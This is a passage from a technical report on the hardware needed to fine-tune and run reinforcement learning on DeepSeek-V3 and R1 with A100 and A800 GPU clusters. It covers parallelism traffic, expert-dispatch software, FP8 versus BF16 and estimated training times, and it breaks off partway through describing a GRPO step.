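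Pipeline parallelism sends little data between GPUs. For each token, a GPU sends 7,168 numbers, or 14 KB in BF16, to the next group of layers, and in the backward pass it sends a gradient of the same size to the previous group. With 16 pipeline stages, a GPU needs about 125 microseconds to compute its share of a token and about 1 microsecond to send both the numbers and the gradient at 25 GB/s. Even at 3 GB/s, sending them takes 9 microseconds (author's calculation).

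The price of a pipeline is idle time. The software divides each batch into micro-batches, which move through the stages one after another. The last stage has nothing to do until the first micro-batch arrives, and the first stage runs out of work before the last one finishes. For p stages and m micro-batches, Narayanan and colleagues give the idle time as a fraction of the ideal computing time:

idle time = (p − 1) / m

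With 16 pipeline stages and 64 micro-batches, the idle time is 23% of the compute time. If each GPU holds v separate blocks of layers instead of one, the idle time falls by a factor of v, but the traffic grows by the same factor. This is usually worthwhile even on a slow network, because pipeline traffic is so small. Small fine-tuning batches are a greater problem, because they don't contain enough micro-batches to keep a long pipeline busy.

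Ordinary data parallelism sends gradients only once per training step. If 256 GPUs hold two copies of DeepSeek-V3, each spread over 128 GPUs, every GPU has 5.2 billion parameters and sends about 10.5 GB per step to combine the gradients and distribute the new weights. This takes 0.4 seconds at 25 GB/s and 3.4 seconds at 3 GB/s. Computing a step of 500,000 tokens takes about 4 seconds, so clusters with slow networks need larger batches or a single copy of the model (author's calculation).

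With expert parallelism, each MoE layer starts with a dispatch stage, in which the GPUs send every token to the GPUs that hold its eight experts. Once the experts have finished, the combine stage sends their outputs back and adds them up. Both stages are all-to-all exchanges, since any GPU may have tokens for any other.

### Full sharding over InfiniBand

Full sharding (ZeRO stage 3 or FSDP) moves weights as well as gradients. Its three transfers, two for the weights and one for the gradients, take place in every micro-batch, and in BF16 each brings about 1.34 TB into every node. The software can bring each weight into a node once and pass it on to the other GPUs over NVLink, so the time depends on how many network cards the node has:

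| 200 Gbit/s cards per node | One transfer | Three transfers | Tokens per GPU for equal computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.7 s | 20 s | 10,000 |
| 4 | 13 s | 40 s | 20,000 |
| 1 | 54 s | 161 s | 80,000 |

These figures are the author's calculations at the cards' nominal speed. The last column shows how many tokens each GPU must process per micro-batch for computation to take as long as the transfers. Because the traffic does not depend on the number of tokens, full sharding suits large micro-batches and long texts.

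ScienceOne's recommended configuration gave each GPU up to 16,000 tokens, made up of a quarter of each of two long texts. On A100s with eight network cards per node, the computing would take about 32 seconds and the transfers about 20. Good software can run most of the transfers during the computing, so the network need not slow the run much. With one network card per node, the transfers would take five times as long as the computing. The cluster could still run ScienceOne's recipe, but its GPUs would be idle most of the time.

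The A800's slower NVLink is also most noticeable under full sharding. Each GPU needs all the weights and receives seven-eighths of them from the other GPUs in its node. At 80% of nominal NVLink speed, each transfer takes 4.9 seconds on an A100 and 7.3 seconds on an A800. The A800's NVLink therefore only just keeps up with eight InfiniBand cards, but it doesn't slow them much (author's calculation).

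Narayanan and colleagues found that, on A100s, combining tensor, pipeline and data parallelism was 70% faster than full sharding with ZeRO stage 3 for models of 175 and 530 billion parameters. They attribute the difference to less traffic between nodes. Those models had no experts, so the GPUs did far more arithmetic for each weight they received than they would with DeepSeek-V3. Full sharding should therefore slow an MoE model more, given the same amount of text.

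The software can also combine full sharding with expert parallelism. If the experts of each layer are spread over eight nodes, each node collects only the weights of the attention layers and of its own eighth of the experts. This reduces a transfer from 1.34 TB to about 0.2 TB, and its duration with eight cards from 6.7 seconds to 1 second (author's calculation). However, the network then has to carry tokens to the experts.

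### Expert parallelism over InfiniBand

A token has to reach eight experts, and its representation consists of 7,168 numbers of two bytes each:

8 × 7,168 × 2 bytes = 115 KB per transfer

Each of the 58 MoE layers has one dispatch and one combine, which makes 116 transfers in the forward pass. The backward pass adds another 116 because the gradients take the same routes in reverse. The total is 232 transfers, or 26.6 MB per token.

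Much of this traffic is duplication, since several of a token's experts may be in the same node. DeepSeek-V3 takes advantage of this by limiting each token to four nodes. In Zhao and colleagues' layout, each of eight nodes holds 32 of a layer's experts. The software sends one copy of the token over InfiniBand to each node with a chosen expert, then distributes it within the node over NVLink. This at least halves the InfiniBand traffic, to 13.3 MB per token. In practice the traffic is a little lower, because some tokens have experts in their own node.

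| | Traffic per token | At 25 GB/s per GPU | At 3 GB/s per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy for each expert | 26.6 MB | 1.1 ms | 8.5 ms |
| One copy for each node, at most four | 13.3 MB | 0.5 ms | 4.3 ms |

An A100 spends 2.0 ms computing per token. With one network card per GPU, transfers take a quarter to half as long as the computation, and the GPU can keep computing while they run. With one card per node, transfers take two to four times as long as the computation, so no schedule can fully overlap the two (author's calculation). Splitting the layers into pipeline stages does not change these ratios because it reduces computation and traffic by the same factor.

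*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the company's next model, gives a stricter test of whether the experts' arithmetic alone takes long enough to cover the time spent on traffic. An expert does 6hd operations per token, where h is the hidden size and d is the expert's width. Sending the token and returning its result takes 3h bytes if dispatch uses FP8 and combine uses BF16. The ratio is 2d operations per byte, so for V4-Pro each GB/s of network bandwidth is enough for 6.1 TFLOPS of computing.

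DeepSeek-V3's experts are narrower, with a d of 2,048. If both directions use BF16, a token and its result take 4h bytes, and each GB/s of bandwidth supports 3.1 TFLOPS of computation. An A100 with its own network card can then sustain 77 TFLOPS, which is below the assumed 125 TFLOPS. If sending only one copy of each token per node halves the traffic, the limit rises to 154 TFLOPS, which is above the assumed rate. With one card per node, the limit is only 19 TFLOPS per GPU even with the reduced traffic (author's calculation). An A100 cluster's performance therefore depends a good deal on whether its software avoids sending duplicate copies to the same node.

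### Measurements on H100s

NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that these exchanges took 20 to 60% of training time before optimization. The low end is for DeepSeek-V3 on a newer system that links all 64 GPUs of an expert-parallel group by NVLink. On H100s, where a group of 64 GPUs spans eight nodes, the share was 40 to 60%.

They also timed single exchanges with DeepSeek-V3's dimensions and 4,096-token texts. The table compares the ordinary all-to-all in NCCL, NVIDIA's standard communication library, with HybridEP, the company's specialized software for MoE models.

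| H100s sharing the experts | Dispatch, ordinary | Dispatch, HybridEP | Combine, ordinary | Combine, HybridEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (one node) | 1.27 ms | 0.66 ms | 1.28 ms | 0.62 ms |
| 16 | 5.77 ms | 1.49 ms | 5.63 ms | 1.69 ms |
| 32 | 8.06 ms | 3.06 ms | 7.82 ms | 3.09 ms |
| 64 | 9.16 ms | 4.63 ms | 8.73 ms | 4.40 ms |

The largest jump comes between 8 and 16 GPUs, when traffic first leaves the node. At 64 GPUs, each GPU sends 470 MB, about 410 MB of it to other nodes. A 400 Gbit/s network card needs at least 8.2 ms to send that much, so the ordinary all-to-all, at 9.16 ms, is already close to the network's limit. HybridEP can be twice as fast only because it sends fewer duplicates (author's calculation). Removing duplicates doesn't in principle require a newer chip, which is encouraging for A100 owners.

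Even with a fast dispatcher (the software that handles dispatch and combine), the exchanges took 30 to 40% of DeepSeek-V3's training time on H100s. Yan and colleagues reduced this to under 5% by overlapping communication with computation. Their schedule pairs the forward pass of one micro-batch with the backward pass of another. Because the two are independent, the GPU can compute for one while the network carries tokens for the other. The schedule also splits the experts' backward pass. The GPU first computes the gradients for the layer's inputs, then computes the gradients for the weights while the network sends the input gradients.

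The method hides about 93% of the communication. It works best with many micro-batches, because the first forward pass and the last backward pass have no other pass to overlap with. It also uses some of the GPU's computing power to manage the transfers. In NVIDIA's benchmark, DeepSeek's dispatcher, DeepEP, occupied 20 of the GPU's processing blocks (streaming multiprocessors) and made matrix multiplications about 20% less efficient.

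### Whether older networks are the obstacle

People often assume that A100 clusters are unsuited to very large MoE models because their networks are half as fast as those of H100 clusters. But an A100 also produces and consumes data more slowly. Relative to its arithmetic speed, an A100 with its own InfiniBand card has more bandwidth than an H100:

| GPU and cards per node | InfiniBand per GPU | InfiniBand per BF16 TFLOPS | NVLink per direction | NVLink per BF16 TFLOPS |
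|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, eight 200 Gbit/s cards | 25 GB/s | 80 MB/s | 300 GB/s | 960 MB/s |
| A800, eight 200 Gbit/s cards | 25 GB/s | 80 MB/s | 200 GB/s | 640 MB/s |
| A100, four 200 Gbit/s cards | 12.5 GB/s | 40 MB/s | 300 GB/s | 960 MB/s |
| A100, one 200 Gbit/s card | 3.1 GB/s | 10 MB/s | 300 GB/s | 960 MB/s |
| H100, eight 400 Gbit/s cards | 50 GB/s | 51 MB/s | 450 GB/s | 455 MB/s |
| H800, eight 400 Gbit/s cards | 50 GB/s | 51 MB/s | 200 GB/s | 202 MB/s |

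The ratios are the author's calculations. When an H100 or H800 computes in FP8, its figures per TFLOPS halve, but sending tokens in FP8 partly offsets this. Zhao and colleagues used FP8 for dispatch and kept BF16 for combine, which needs more precision. An A100 could also send tokens in FP8 if the software converted them, because the network only moves the bytes.

NVIDIA's measurements can be used to estimate the effect on a training step. At 40% of peak throughput, computing the forward and backward passes of one layer for 4,096 tokens per GPU takes 42 ms on an H100 and 135 ms on an A100. The times for the four exchanges are those measured on 64 H100s, scaled for other clusters on the assumption that exchange time is inversely proportional to network speed.

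| Cluster | Exchanges, ordinary | Share of time | Exchanges without duplicates | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, eight 400 Gbit/s cards | 36 ms | 46% | 18 ms | 30% |
| A100, eight 200 Gbit/s cards | 72 ms | 35% | 36 ms | 21% |
| A100, four 200 Gbit/s cards | 143 ms | 52% | 72 ms | 35% |
| A100, one 200 Gbit/s card | 573 ms | 81% | 289 ms | 68% |

These are the author's estimates, and they assume that communication and computation do not overlap. The H100 row agrees with NVIDIA's measured shares of 40 to 60% for ordinary exchanges and 30 to 40% with a fast dispatcher, which lends some support to the other rows. By these estimates, an A100 cluster with eight cards per node loses a smaller share of its time to the network than an H100 cluster, and one with four cards per node loses about the same share.

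Having only one network card per node is an obstacle. *HeterMoE* (2025), a study of MoE training on mixed GPUs, found that communication over 20 Gbit/s (2.5 GB/s) links took up to 70% of the training time. Computation took too little time to overlap with all of the communication. The study used different models and GPUs, but its result is close to the estimate in the last row.

*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes DeepSeek's A100 cluster, which has one 200 Gbit/s network card for every eight GPUs. DeepSeek chose this layout in 2021, when most of the models it expected to train had less than a billion parameters and a single card was enough. For MoE training, the paper proposes a new design with several cards per node.

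The A800's reduced NVLink speed matters less than the number of network cards in each node. The H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3 have the same NVLink speed, yet they compute much faster and so need data faster. Zhao and colleagues report a 4 to 1 ratio of usable NVLink to InfiniBand bandwidth in those H800 nodes. In an A800 node with eight 200 Gbit/s network cards, the ratio is 8 to 1, so NVLink has ample capacity to forward tokens arriving from other nodes.

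InfiniBand traffic to an A100 must pass through PCIe 4, an older link that is hardly faster than the network card itself. If the software is also sending gradients to host memory, the two transfers compete for PCIe bandwidth. Zhao and colleagues describe the same conflict on their newer nodes, where copying data between host and GPU slowed expert-parallel traffic. A run that combines offloading with expert parallelism across nodes may therefore be slower than separate estimates for each would suggest.

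### Keeping the experts inside a node

On a cluster with few network cards, placing all the experts of a few layers on each node's eight GPUs avoids most of the problem. Every dispatch and combine then stays on NVLink, and InfiniBand carries only the pipeline traffic between nodes and, if there are several copies of the model, the gradients.

verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning, recommends such layouts in *Training DeepSeek 671b* (2025):

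| GPUs | Nodes | Pipeline stages | GPUs sharing each layer's experts | GPUs sharing the attention matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| 128 | 16 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 256 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 512 | 64 | 16 | 32 | 1 |

verl wrote the recipe for H20s with 96 GB, so the smallest layout may not fit on 80 GB A100s. Up to 256 GPUs, though, no layout needs to send tokens to experts in other nodes. The same eight GPUs can split both the attention matrices and the experts because NVIDIA's software lets the two parts of a layer use different divisions. Older programs tied them together and would have needed several times as many GPUs.

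Inside a node, expert traffic takes about 0.10 ms per token on A100s and 0.15 ms on A800s, or 5 to 7% of the computing time, even if the software sends a separate copy to every expert. A single InfiniBand card per node can handle the pipeline traffic, which adds roughly another 7% (author's calculation). Even a poorly connected A100 cluster therefore has a good enough network for this layout, provided the GPUs in each node have full NVLink connections. On plug-in cards, most of the expert traffic would have to use PCIe and would take 0.9 ms or more per token, close to half the computing time.

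The layout's drawbacks are that it needs 12 to 16 pipeline stages, which causes idle time, and that it leaves 32 experts of every layer on each GPU. A larger expert-parallel group would hold fewer experts per GPU and need fewer stages. Either layout is possible on a cluster with eight cards per node, and the better choice depends on batch size and what the available software supports.

### DeepEP and the A100

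Ordinary all-to-all software suits exchanges in which the amount each GPU will send is known in advance. In an MoE layer, the amounts change with every batch, and each token is only 7 KB in FP8 or 14 KB in BF16. With ordinary software, the GPU has to sort the tokens into one buffer per destination before the CPU can start the transfer. *UCCL-EP* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepEP avoids this. The GPU sends commands directly to the network card, token by token, so the first tokens are in transit while it prepares the rest. DeepEP sends one copy of a token to each node, and adds up the outputs of experts in the same node before sending the sum back.

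DeepSeek wrote the *DeepEP* software (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) for its own H800 cluster. The documentation reports 153 GB/s inside a node, close to the practical limit of NVLink, and about 51 GB/s per GPU across 64 GPUs, which matches the nominal speed of the network cards.

A100s use the older Ampere design and lack some of the Hopper features that expert-parallel communication software relies on. One is the Tensor Memory Accelerator, a unit that copies blocks of data while the rest of the GPU computes. NVIDIA's *Optimizing Communication for Mixture-of-Experts Training with Hybrid Expert Parallel* reports that HybridEP depends on this unit and needs only about four of an H100's processing blocks to nearly reach the network card's full speed. DeepEP also uses a memory instruction in a way that NVIDIA does not officially define. Its developers checked the results on Hopper and added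 a switch to disable this use on other platforms.

The first version of DeepEP lists Ampere among its supported architectures, but its roadmap limits A100 support to traffic inside a node. The requirements for DeepEP V2 list only Hopper and other GPUs that support the same instructions. V2 needs four to six streaming multiprocessors where the first version used 24, which widens the gap between what Hopper and Ampere owners can run.

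The restriction also affects training libraries. According to verl, its ready-made software image does not run on A100s, and users may have to reinstall DeepEP. jason9693, in *[build] Add A100 support*, proposed changes in April 2026 that would let slime, another RL framework, run on A100s. The changes build DeepEP without its Hopper features and without NVSHMEM, the library that DeepEP's first version needs for traffic between nodes, so this build can serve only GPUs in the same node. Four other components also need patches, one with about 4,700 lines of changes. The proposal's example is a 30-billion-parameter model with DeepSeek-V3's architecture, and it includes no speeds.

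A100 users who need expert parallelism across nodes can use NCCL's ordinary all-to-all instead of DeepEP. PyTorch and the cloud company Nebius trained the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 in BF16 on 256 B200s, a much newer chip, with each layer's experts spread over 32 GPUs. Replacing the ordinary all-to-all with DeepEP raised throughput by 32%. For A100s with eight cards per node, the estimate above implies a smaller gain of about 21% from removing duplicates, because the GPUs spend more of their time computing (author's calculation). An A100 run without DeepEP should therefore be somewhat slower but still practical.

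Some alternatives depend less on the chip. Mao and colleagues' software keeps DeepEP's method but has the GPU pass short instructions to the CPU, which operates the network card. On all-NVIDIA hardware it was about as fast as DeepEP. On 128 AMD GPUs it trained a shortened DeepSeek-V3, with 32 layers and 379 billion parameters, up to 45% faster than AMD's version of Megatron. On a 400 Gbit/s network with FP8 tokens, the CPU has to handle up to seven million instructions per second for each GPU. With BF16 tokens and a 200 Gbit/s card, the rate is a quarter of that (author's calculation), so the approach should suit A100 servers, though it is still untested there at full scale. *NCCL EP* (2026) describes NVIDIA's work to build similar functions into NCCL itself, using code partly adapted from DeepEP.

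## Arithmetic speed without FP8 and how long a run takes

The A100's slower arithmetic and lack of FP8 support matter little for supervised fine-tuning, because there is little text to process. By the estimates below, 256 A100s need less than half an hour for one pass through 40,000 examples. Repeating V3's pre-training on the same cluster would take years.

### Converting the weights to BF16

DeepSeek publishes the weights of V3 and R1 in FP8, a format the A100 and A800 cannot compute in. *4✖8✖A800服务器部署满血版DeepSeek-R1-671B步骤* (2025), a user's guide to installing R1 on four A800 servers, describes a first attempt that failed because FP8 needs compute capability 8.9 (NVIDIA's version number for a chip's features) and the A800 has 8.0. The user had to convert the weights, a 642 GB download, to BF16.

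An FP8 number of the kind DeepSeek uses has four bits for the exponent and three for the digits, so it can take only eight values between one power of two and the next. To cover a wider range, DeepSeek adds a scaling factor for every block of 128 by 128 weights, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains. The conversion multiplies the two:

BF16 weight = FP8 number × scaling factor of its block

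Rounding to FP8 can move a weight by about 6%, while rounding the product to BF16 adds at most 0.4% (author's calculation). Converting the published weights to BF16 therefore loses almost no precision, but it can't restore what was lost in rounding to FP8.

DeepSeek provides a short program for this step. In NVIDIA's fine-tuning guide for V3, users run it before they import the model. *DeepSeek R1 with 128xH100*, THUDM's guide for the RL framework slime, also starts from a BF16 copy, as does a fine-tuning guide from the cloud company HPC-AI. The BF16 files are twice as large, at about 1.34 TB, and the owner needs disk space for both versions. The estimates of GPU memory for training don't change, because they already assume BF16 weights.

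Published recipes often train in BF16 even on GPUs that support FP8. verl turns off quantization (storing numbers in fewer bits) when it trains the model on H20s. In vLLM's *DeepSeek R1 with 128xH100*, the training software rounds the weights to FP8 only when it passes them to the software that generates answers. An A100 owner can follow such recipes without changing the training format.

### What the lack of FP8 costs

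The measured gain from FP8 is much smaller than the theoretical doubling of arithmetic speed. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that DeepSeek-V3 ran at 857 TFLOPS per GPU in BF16 and 1,048 in FP8 on GB200s, a newer NVIDIA chip, a gain of 22%. PyTorch and Nebius used FP8 only for the experts on B200s and gained 7% over the same set-up in BF16.

One reason is that DeepSeek-V3 keeps several operations in higher precision, including attention, normalization and the scoring of experts. Another is that matrix multiplications, which FP8 speeds up, take less than half of V3's running time in NVIDIA's measurements, compared with about 70% for Llama 3 405B. If multiplications take half the time and FP8 makes them twice as fast, the whole step runs 1 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 1.33 times as fast (author's calculation). Converting numbers to FP8 also takes time. LMSYS's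 *Unified FP8*, an article on RL training, reports that FP8 can be slower than BF16 with small batches, because the GPU waits for the CPU to start each operation.

A slower chip spends a larger share of its time on multiplications, so FP8 support would probably speed up an A100 by more than 22%, though by well under a factor of two. The A100's lower BF16 speed slows it more than the lack of FP8 does.

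DeepSeek found that FP8 and BF16 give nearly the same quality when it trained a 16-billion-parameter model on 1.33 trillion tokens and a 230-billion-parameter model on about 0.9 trillion. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) continued pre-training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 160 billion tokens in both formats and found nearly identical loss curves. *MegaScale-MoE* (2025), which describes an MoE training system, found the same when it continued training a 176-billion-parameter model from a checkpoint, the closest of these tests to fine-tuning.

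BF16 may be an advantage in RL. LMSYS found that training in BF16 while generating answers in FP8 makes the two stages assign different probabilities to the same text, and that this mismatch grew as models went from 30 billion parameters to a trillion. An A100 cluster that uses BF16 for both stages avoids this source of error.

### Arithmetic per token

In the forward pass, a GPU does two operations with each active weight, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes four more: two for the gradient of the layer's input and two for the gradient of the weight itself. For DeepSeek-V3 this gives

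6 × 37 billion = 222 billion operations per token, or 222 GFLOP

The rule omits the part of attention that compares tokens with one another, which depends on the length of the text. V3 has 61 layers with 128 attention heads each. For every earlier token, a head compares two vectors of 192 numbers and then adds up vectors of 128 numbers. In a text of s tokens, a token has on average s/2 others before it, and the backward pass takes twice as much work as the forward pass. The extra arithmetic per token is therefore

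3 × 61 × 128 × 2 × (192 + 128) × s/2 ≈ 7.5 million × s

| Text length | Active weights | Comparing tokens | Total per token | Share spent comparing tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 222 GFLOP | 15 GFLOP | 237 GFLOP | 6% |
| 4,096 tokens | 222 GFLOP | 31 GFLOP | 253 GFLOP | 12% |
| 32,768 tokens | 222 GFLOP | 246 GFLOP | 468 GFLOP | 53% |
| 65,536 tokens | 222 GFLOP | 491 GFLOP | 713 GFLOP | 69% |

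These are the author's calculations from the published dimensions, and they fit NVIDIA's figures well. In NVIDIA's benchmark with 4,096-token texts, each H100 ran at 368 TFLOPS and processed 1,412 tokens per second, or 261 GFLOP per token. This is slightly more than the calculated 253, probably because V3 uses an extra module in training to predict a second token ahead. According to NVIDIA's Megatron Core report, attention accounts for more than 69% of the arithmetic beyond 64,000 tokens.

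Arithmetic per token grows even faster with text length in models with fewer active parameters. According to *PithTrain* (2026), Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 3 billion active parameters, needs 23 GFLOP per token at 4,000 tokens and 57 at 32,000. Short examples still need little arithmetic per token when the software packs several of them into one long text, as long as it stops tokens from attending to other examples. With this masking, attention made up only about 2% of the arithmetic in the pre-training run that the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes.

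### How fast an A100 can train DeepSeek-V3

The usual measure of training efficiency is model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of a GPU's peak speed that goes into useful model computation:

MFU = tokens per second per GPU × operations per token / peak speed

At 260 GFLOP per token, an A100 running at its peak of 312 TFLOPS (100% MFU) would process 1,200 tokens per second. Real runs lose time to communication, idle pipeline stages and operations other than matrix multiplication. Recomputing activations also takes time, but MFU doesn't count it as useful work. A run that recomputes everything does eight operations per active weight, of which MFU counts only six, so it loses a quarter of its MFU.

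Two BF16 measurements on other GPUs give a plausible range for A100 utilization. DeepSeek-V3 ran at 19% MFU in verl on 96 H20s. NVIDIA reached 320 TFLOPS per GPU, or 32% MFU, with the smaller MoE model Qwen3-235B on 256 H100s. At these utilizations, each A100 would train DeepSeek-V3 at about 230 to 390 tokens per second (author's estimate).

*Skywork-MoE* (2024) describes pre-training a model with 146 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active, on 1,536 A800s with 80 GB each. Each node had 800 Gbit/s of network bandwidth, as much as four 200 Gbit/s cards. The paper reports 38% MFU and 690 tokens per second per GPU. But at 6 × 22 billion operations per token, that speed is 91 TFLOPS, or 29% of the peak. Attention explains part of the difference. Even 29% is near the top of the estimated range, but the model has 16 large experts in each layer, which suit a GPU better than DeepSeek-V3's 256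 small ones.

Huawei's Pangu Team trained a model much closer to DeepSeek-V3 in size and design. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) has 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active, and 256 experts per layer. On about 6,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, the team raised MFU from 18.9% to 30% by improving only the software. Most of the gain came from selective recomputation, less waiting for the CPU, and overlapping communication with computation.

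PyTorch and Nebius achieved much less on their B200s. Their 859 tokens per second per GPU in BF16 corresponds to about 11% of the chip's peak.

| Run | MFU | Speed of an A100 at the same MFU |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 on 256 B200s (PyTorch) | 11% | 130 tokens/s |
| DeepSeek-V3 on 96 H20s (verl) | 19% | 230 tokens/s |
| Pangu Ultra MoE on about 6,000 Ascend chips | 30% | 360 tokens/s |
| Qwen3-235B on 256 H100s (NVIDIA) | 32% | 390 tokens/s |
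| Skywork-MoE on 1,536 A800s | 29–38% | 350–460 tokens/s |

The last column and the first MFU figure are the author's calculations. The B200 result probably understates the MFU of an A100, since faster chips are harder to use fully. *MegaScale-MoE* compared the same MoE model on 32 A100s, H20s and H800s and found that MFU falls as arithmetic speed rises, because routing and copying tokens depend on memory speed, which has grown more slowly. This suggests that an A100 should reach at least the MFU of an H100 with equally good software. It also suggests that verl's 19% is due to the software and the small cluster, because the H20 is the easiest of these chips to use fully.

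According to NVIDIA, software tuning made PyTorch's training program about six times as fast with DeepSeek-V3 on the same GB300 hardware. A100s now get less of this tuning. NVIDIA's benchmarks also force the router to spread tokens evenly across the experts, whereas real text loads them unevenly. The Pangu Team raised MFU by 10% by moving experts between chips as the load changed.

Small experts are inefficient if they receive too few tokens. To multiply tokens by an expert's weights, the GPU reads those weights from memory, at two bytes each, and then does two operations per weight for every token. An A100 with 80 GB can do 153 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so each expert needs about 153 tokens to keep the GPU busy. On an H100, it needs 295. If the eight GPUs of a node share one text of 4,096 tokens, as in verl's smaller layouts, the average expert receives only 128.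 Processing two such texts at once raises the average to 256, which is enough for an A100 but not quite enough for an H100 (author's calculation).

In A100 tests from *Cross-Platform Fused MoE Dispatch in Triton* (2026), the expert layer processed 512 tokens at 111.5 TFLOPS with eight large experts, but at only 7.8 TFLOPS with 256 small ones, which received about 16 tokens each. Fine-tuning batches usually contain far more than 512 tokens, but the tokens still need to reach each expert in large groups.

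### How long a run takes

The next table assumes 230 to 390 tokens per second per A100 and texts of up to about 4,000 tokens. Continued pre-training means further training on ordinary text, usually to teach a model a new language or field.

| Run | Tokens | 128 A100s | 256 A100s | 1,024 A100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 40,000 examples of 2,000 tokens | 80 million | 27–45 minutes | 13–23 minutes | 3–6 minutes |
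| Continued pre-training, small | 10 billion | 2.3–3.9 days | 28–47 hours | 7–12 hours |
| Continued pre-training, large | 1 trillion | 8–13 months | 4–6.5 months | 4–7 weeks |
| Repeating V3's pre-training | 14.8 trillion | 9–16 years | 5–8 years | 1.2–2 years |

All durations are the author's estimates for one pass through the data. If the software were as inefficient as in the B200 test, runs would take nearly twice as long as the upper estimates. If all 100,000 examples in ScienceOne-AI's training set had the maximum length of 32,000 tokens, one pass would take 256 A100s between 16 and 27 hours. Shorter examples would take considerably less time.

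Other work can take longer than the training in a short SFT run. Training on 80 million tokens in batches of 500,000 takes 160 steps. If the CPUs take five seconds to update the weights after each step, the updates add 13 minutes. Writing one checkpoint of about 8 TB at 10 GB/s takes another 13 minutes (author's calculation). Longer runs lose time to interruptions. In the Beam run on NVIDIA's B300s, warming up after restarts lowered the average MFU from 21% to 18%.

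Even so, memory limits SFT far more than arithmetic does. One server with eight A100s could do the arithmetic for the 40,000 examples in 7 to 12 hours, but its 640 GB of GPU memory cannot hold even half of the BF16 weights, let alone the optimizer state. A cluster with enough GPUs to hold the model therefore has far more arithmetic speed than a modest SFT run needs.

The GPU time also costs little. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), by the Ling Team at the Chinese company Ant Group, lists a price of 10 yuan per hour for an unnamed chip with the A100's speed and memory and no FP8 support. At that price, the GPU time costs 570 to 970 yuan for the 40,000 examples and 71,000 to 121,000 yuan for 10 billion tokens (author's calculation).

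In pre-training, DeepSeek's H800s processed about 1,540 tokens per second each, four to seven times the estimate for an A100 (author's calculation). Large MoE models can still be pre-trained on mixed and older hardware. Ant trained Ling-Plus, a 290-billion-parameter model, on 9 trillion tokens using five types of chip, including one with the same figures as the A100. The team estimates that a lower-specification system cost about 20% less per token than one with H100-class chips. It also warns that small numerical differences between types of chip can add up over a long run, which is a reason to check the results after moving a training recipe to A100s.

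### Missing and slow kernels

These estimates assume that the A100 has efficient kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a GPU. The essential ones for V3 and R1 are BF16 matrix multiplication, attention, and grouped multiplication, which processes many experts at once. All three exist for the A100. *Skywork* (2023) reports 56.5% MFU for training Skywork-13B, a model without experts, on 512 A800s with the attention kernel FlashAttention 2.

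A program without grouped multiplication may process the experts one at a time. In the A100 tests mentioned above, replacing such a loop with one grouped kernel made the expert layer of Mixtral-8x7B 15.4 times as fast for 512 tokens. The kernel is written in Triton, a programming language that works on GPUs from several generations and manufacturers, so owners of older chips can use it without waiting for NVIDIA.

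Models released after R1 are harder to support. DeepSeek-V4 uses sparse attention, in which a small component called an indexer scores the earlier tokens and the model attends only to the highest-scoring ones. This reduces the computation for long texts but requires new kernels for the indexer and the attention. verl's *Megatron Lite backend*, a guide from June 2026, includes examples of SFT and RL for V4 that use 128 GPUs by default. The examples' fused kernels, which combine several steps in one program, are for Hopper and Blackwell, the two generations after the A100's. Even Hopper users needed a development version of an NVIDIA library, because the released version lacked part of the indexer.

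An A100 could in principle do without these kernels by computing ordinary attention over all earlier tokens and then masking out those that the indexer did not choose. This gives the same result with more work. For a model with V3's dimensions, full attention takes about 12% of the arithmetic at 4,096 tokens, so the waste would be small in SFT on short examples. At 32,768 tokens it takes more than half, and much of the benefit of sparse attention would be lost (author's calculation). Someone would still have to write and test this code for each new kind of attention. Until then, V3 and R1 are safer choices for an A100 cluster than newer models, even those that would fit in its memory.

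## Reinforcement learning and its extra hardware

In reinforcement learning, generating the answers (rollout) usually takes longer than training on them. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that rollout takes 50 to 80% of the time of a step. This narrows the disadvantage of older chips, because generation depends mostly on memory bandwidth, and an A100 has 61% of an H800's bandwidth but only 32% of its BF16 arithmetic speed. But the cluster also needs a second copy of the model for generation, and RL adds a new source of instability because the programs that generate and train don't compute quite the same probabilities.

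### One step of GRPO

GRPO stands for group relative policy optimization, and "policy" is the RL term for the model in training. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the supplement to DeepSeek's paper in *Nature*, gives the formulas. One step runs as follows:

1. An inference engine, a program such as vLLM or SGLang that is built for fast text generation, writes a group of answers to each question.
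2. Another program scores each answer, for example by comparing it with a known solution or running code against tests. Questions without a checkable answer need a reward model, a language model trained to give scores.
3. The software turns each reward r into an advantage A, which compares the answer with the others in its group:

   Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

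4. The training software runs a forward and a backward pass over the answers and updates the weights, so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely.
5. The inference engine receives the new weights, and the next step begins.

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and two answers are correct. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing. Many recipes discard such groups, but generating them still takes cluster time.

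The update in the fourth step maximizes the average, over the group, of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ) − β × D

Here ρᵢ is the answer's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. The clip function limits this ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2 if ε is 0.2. Once a good answer has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further gains nothing, so one batch can't move the model far. D estimates how far the model has drifted from a frozen reference model, and β sets the penalty for drifting. Most software computes ρ separately for each token.

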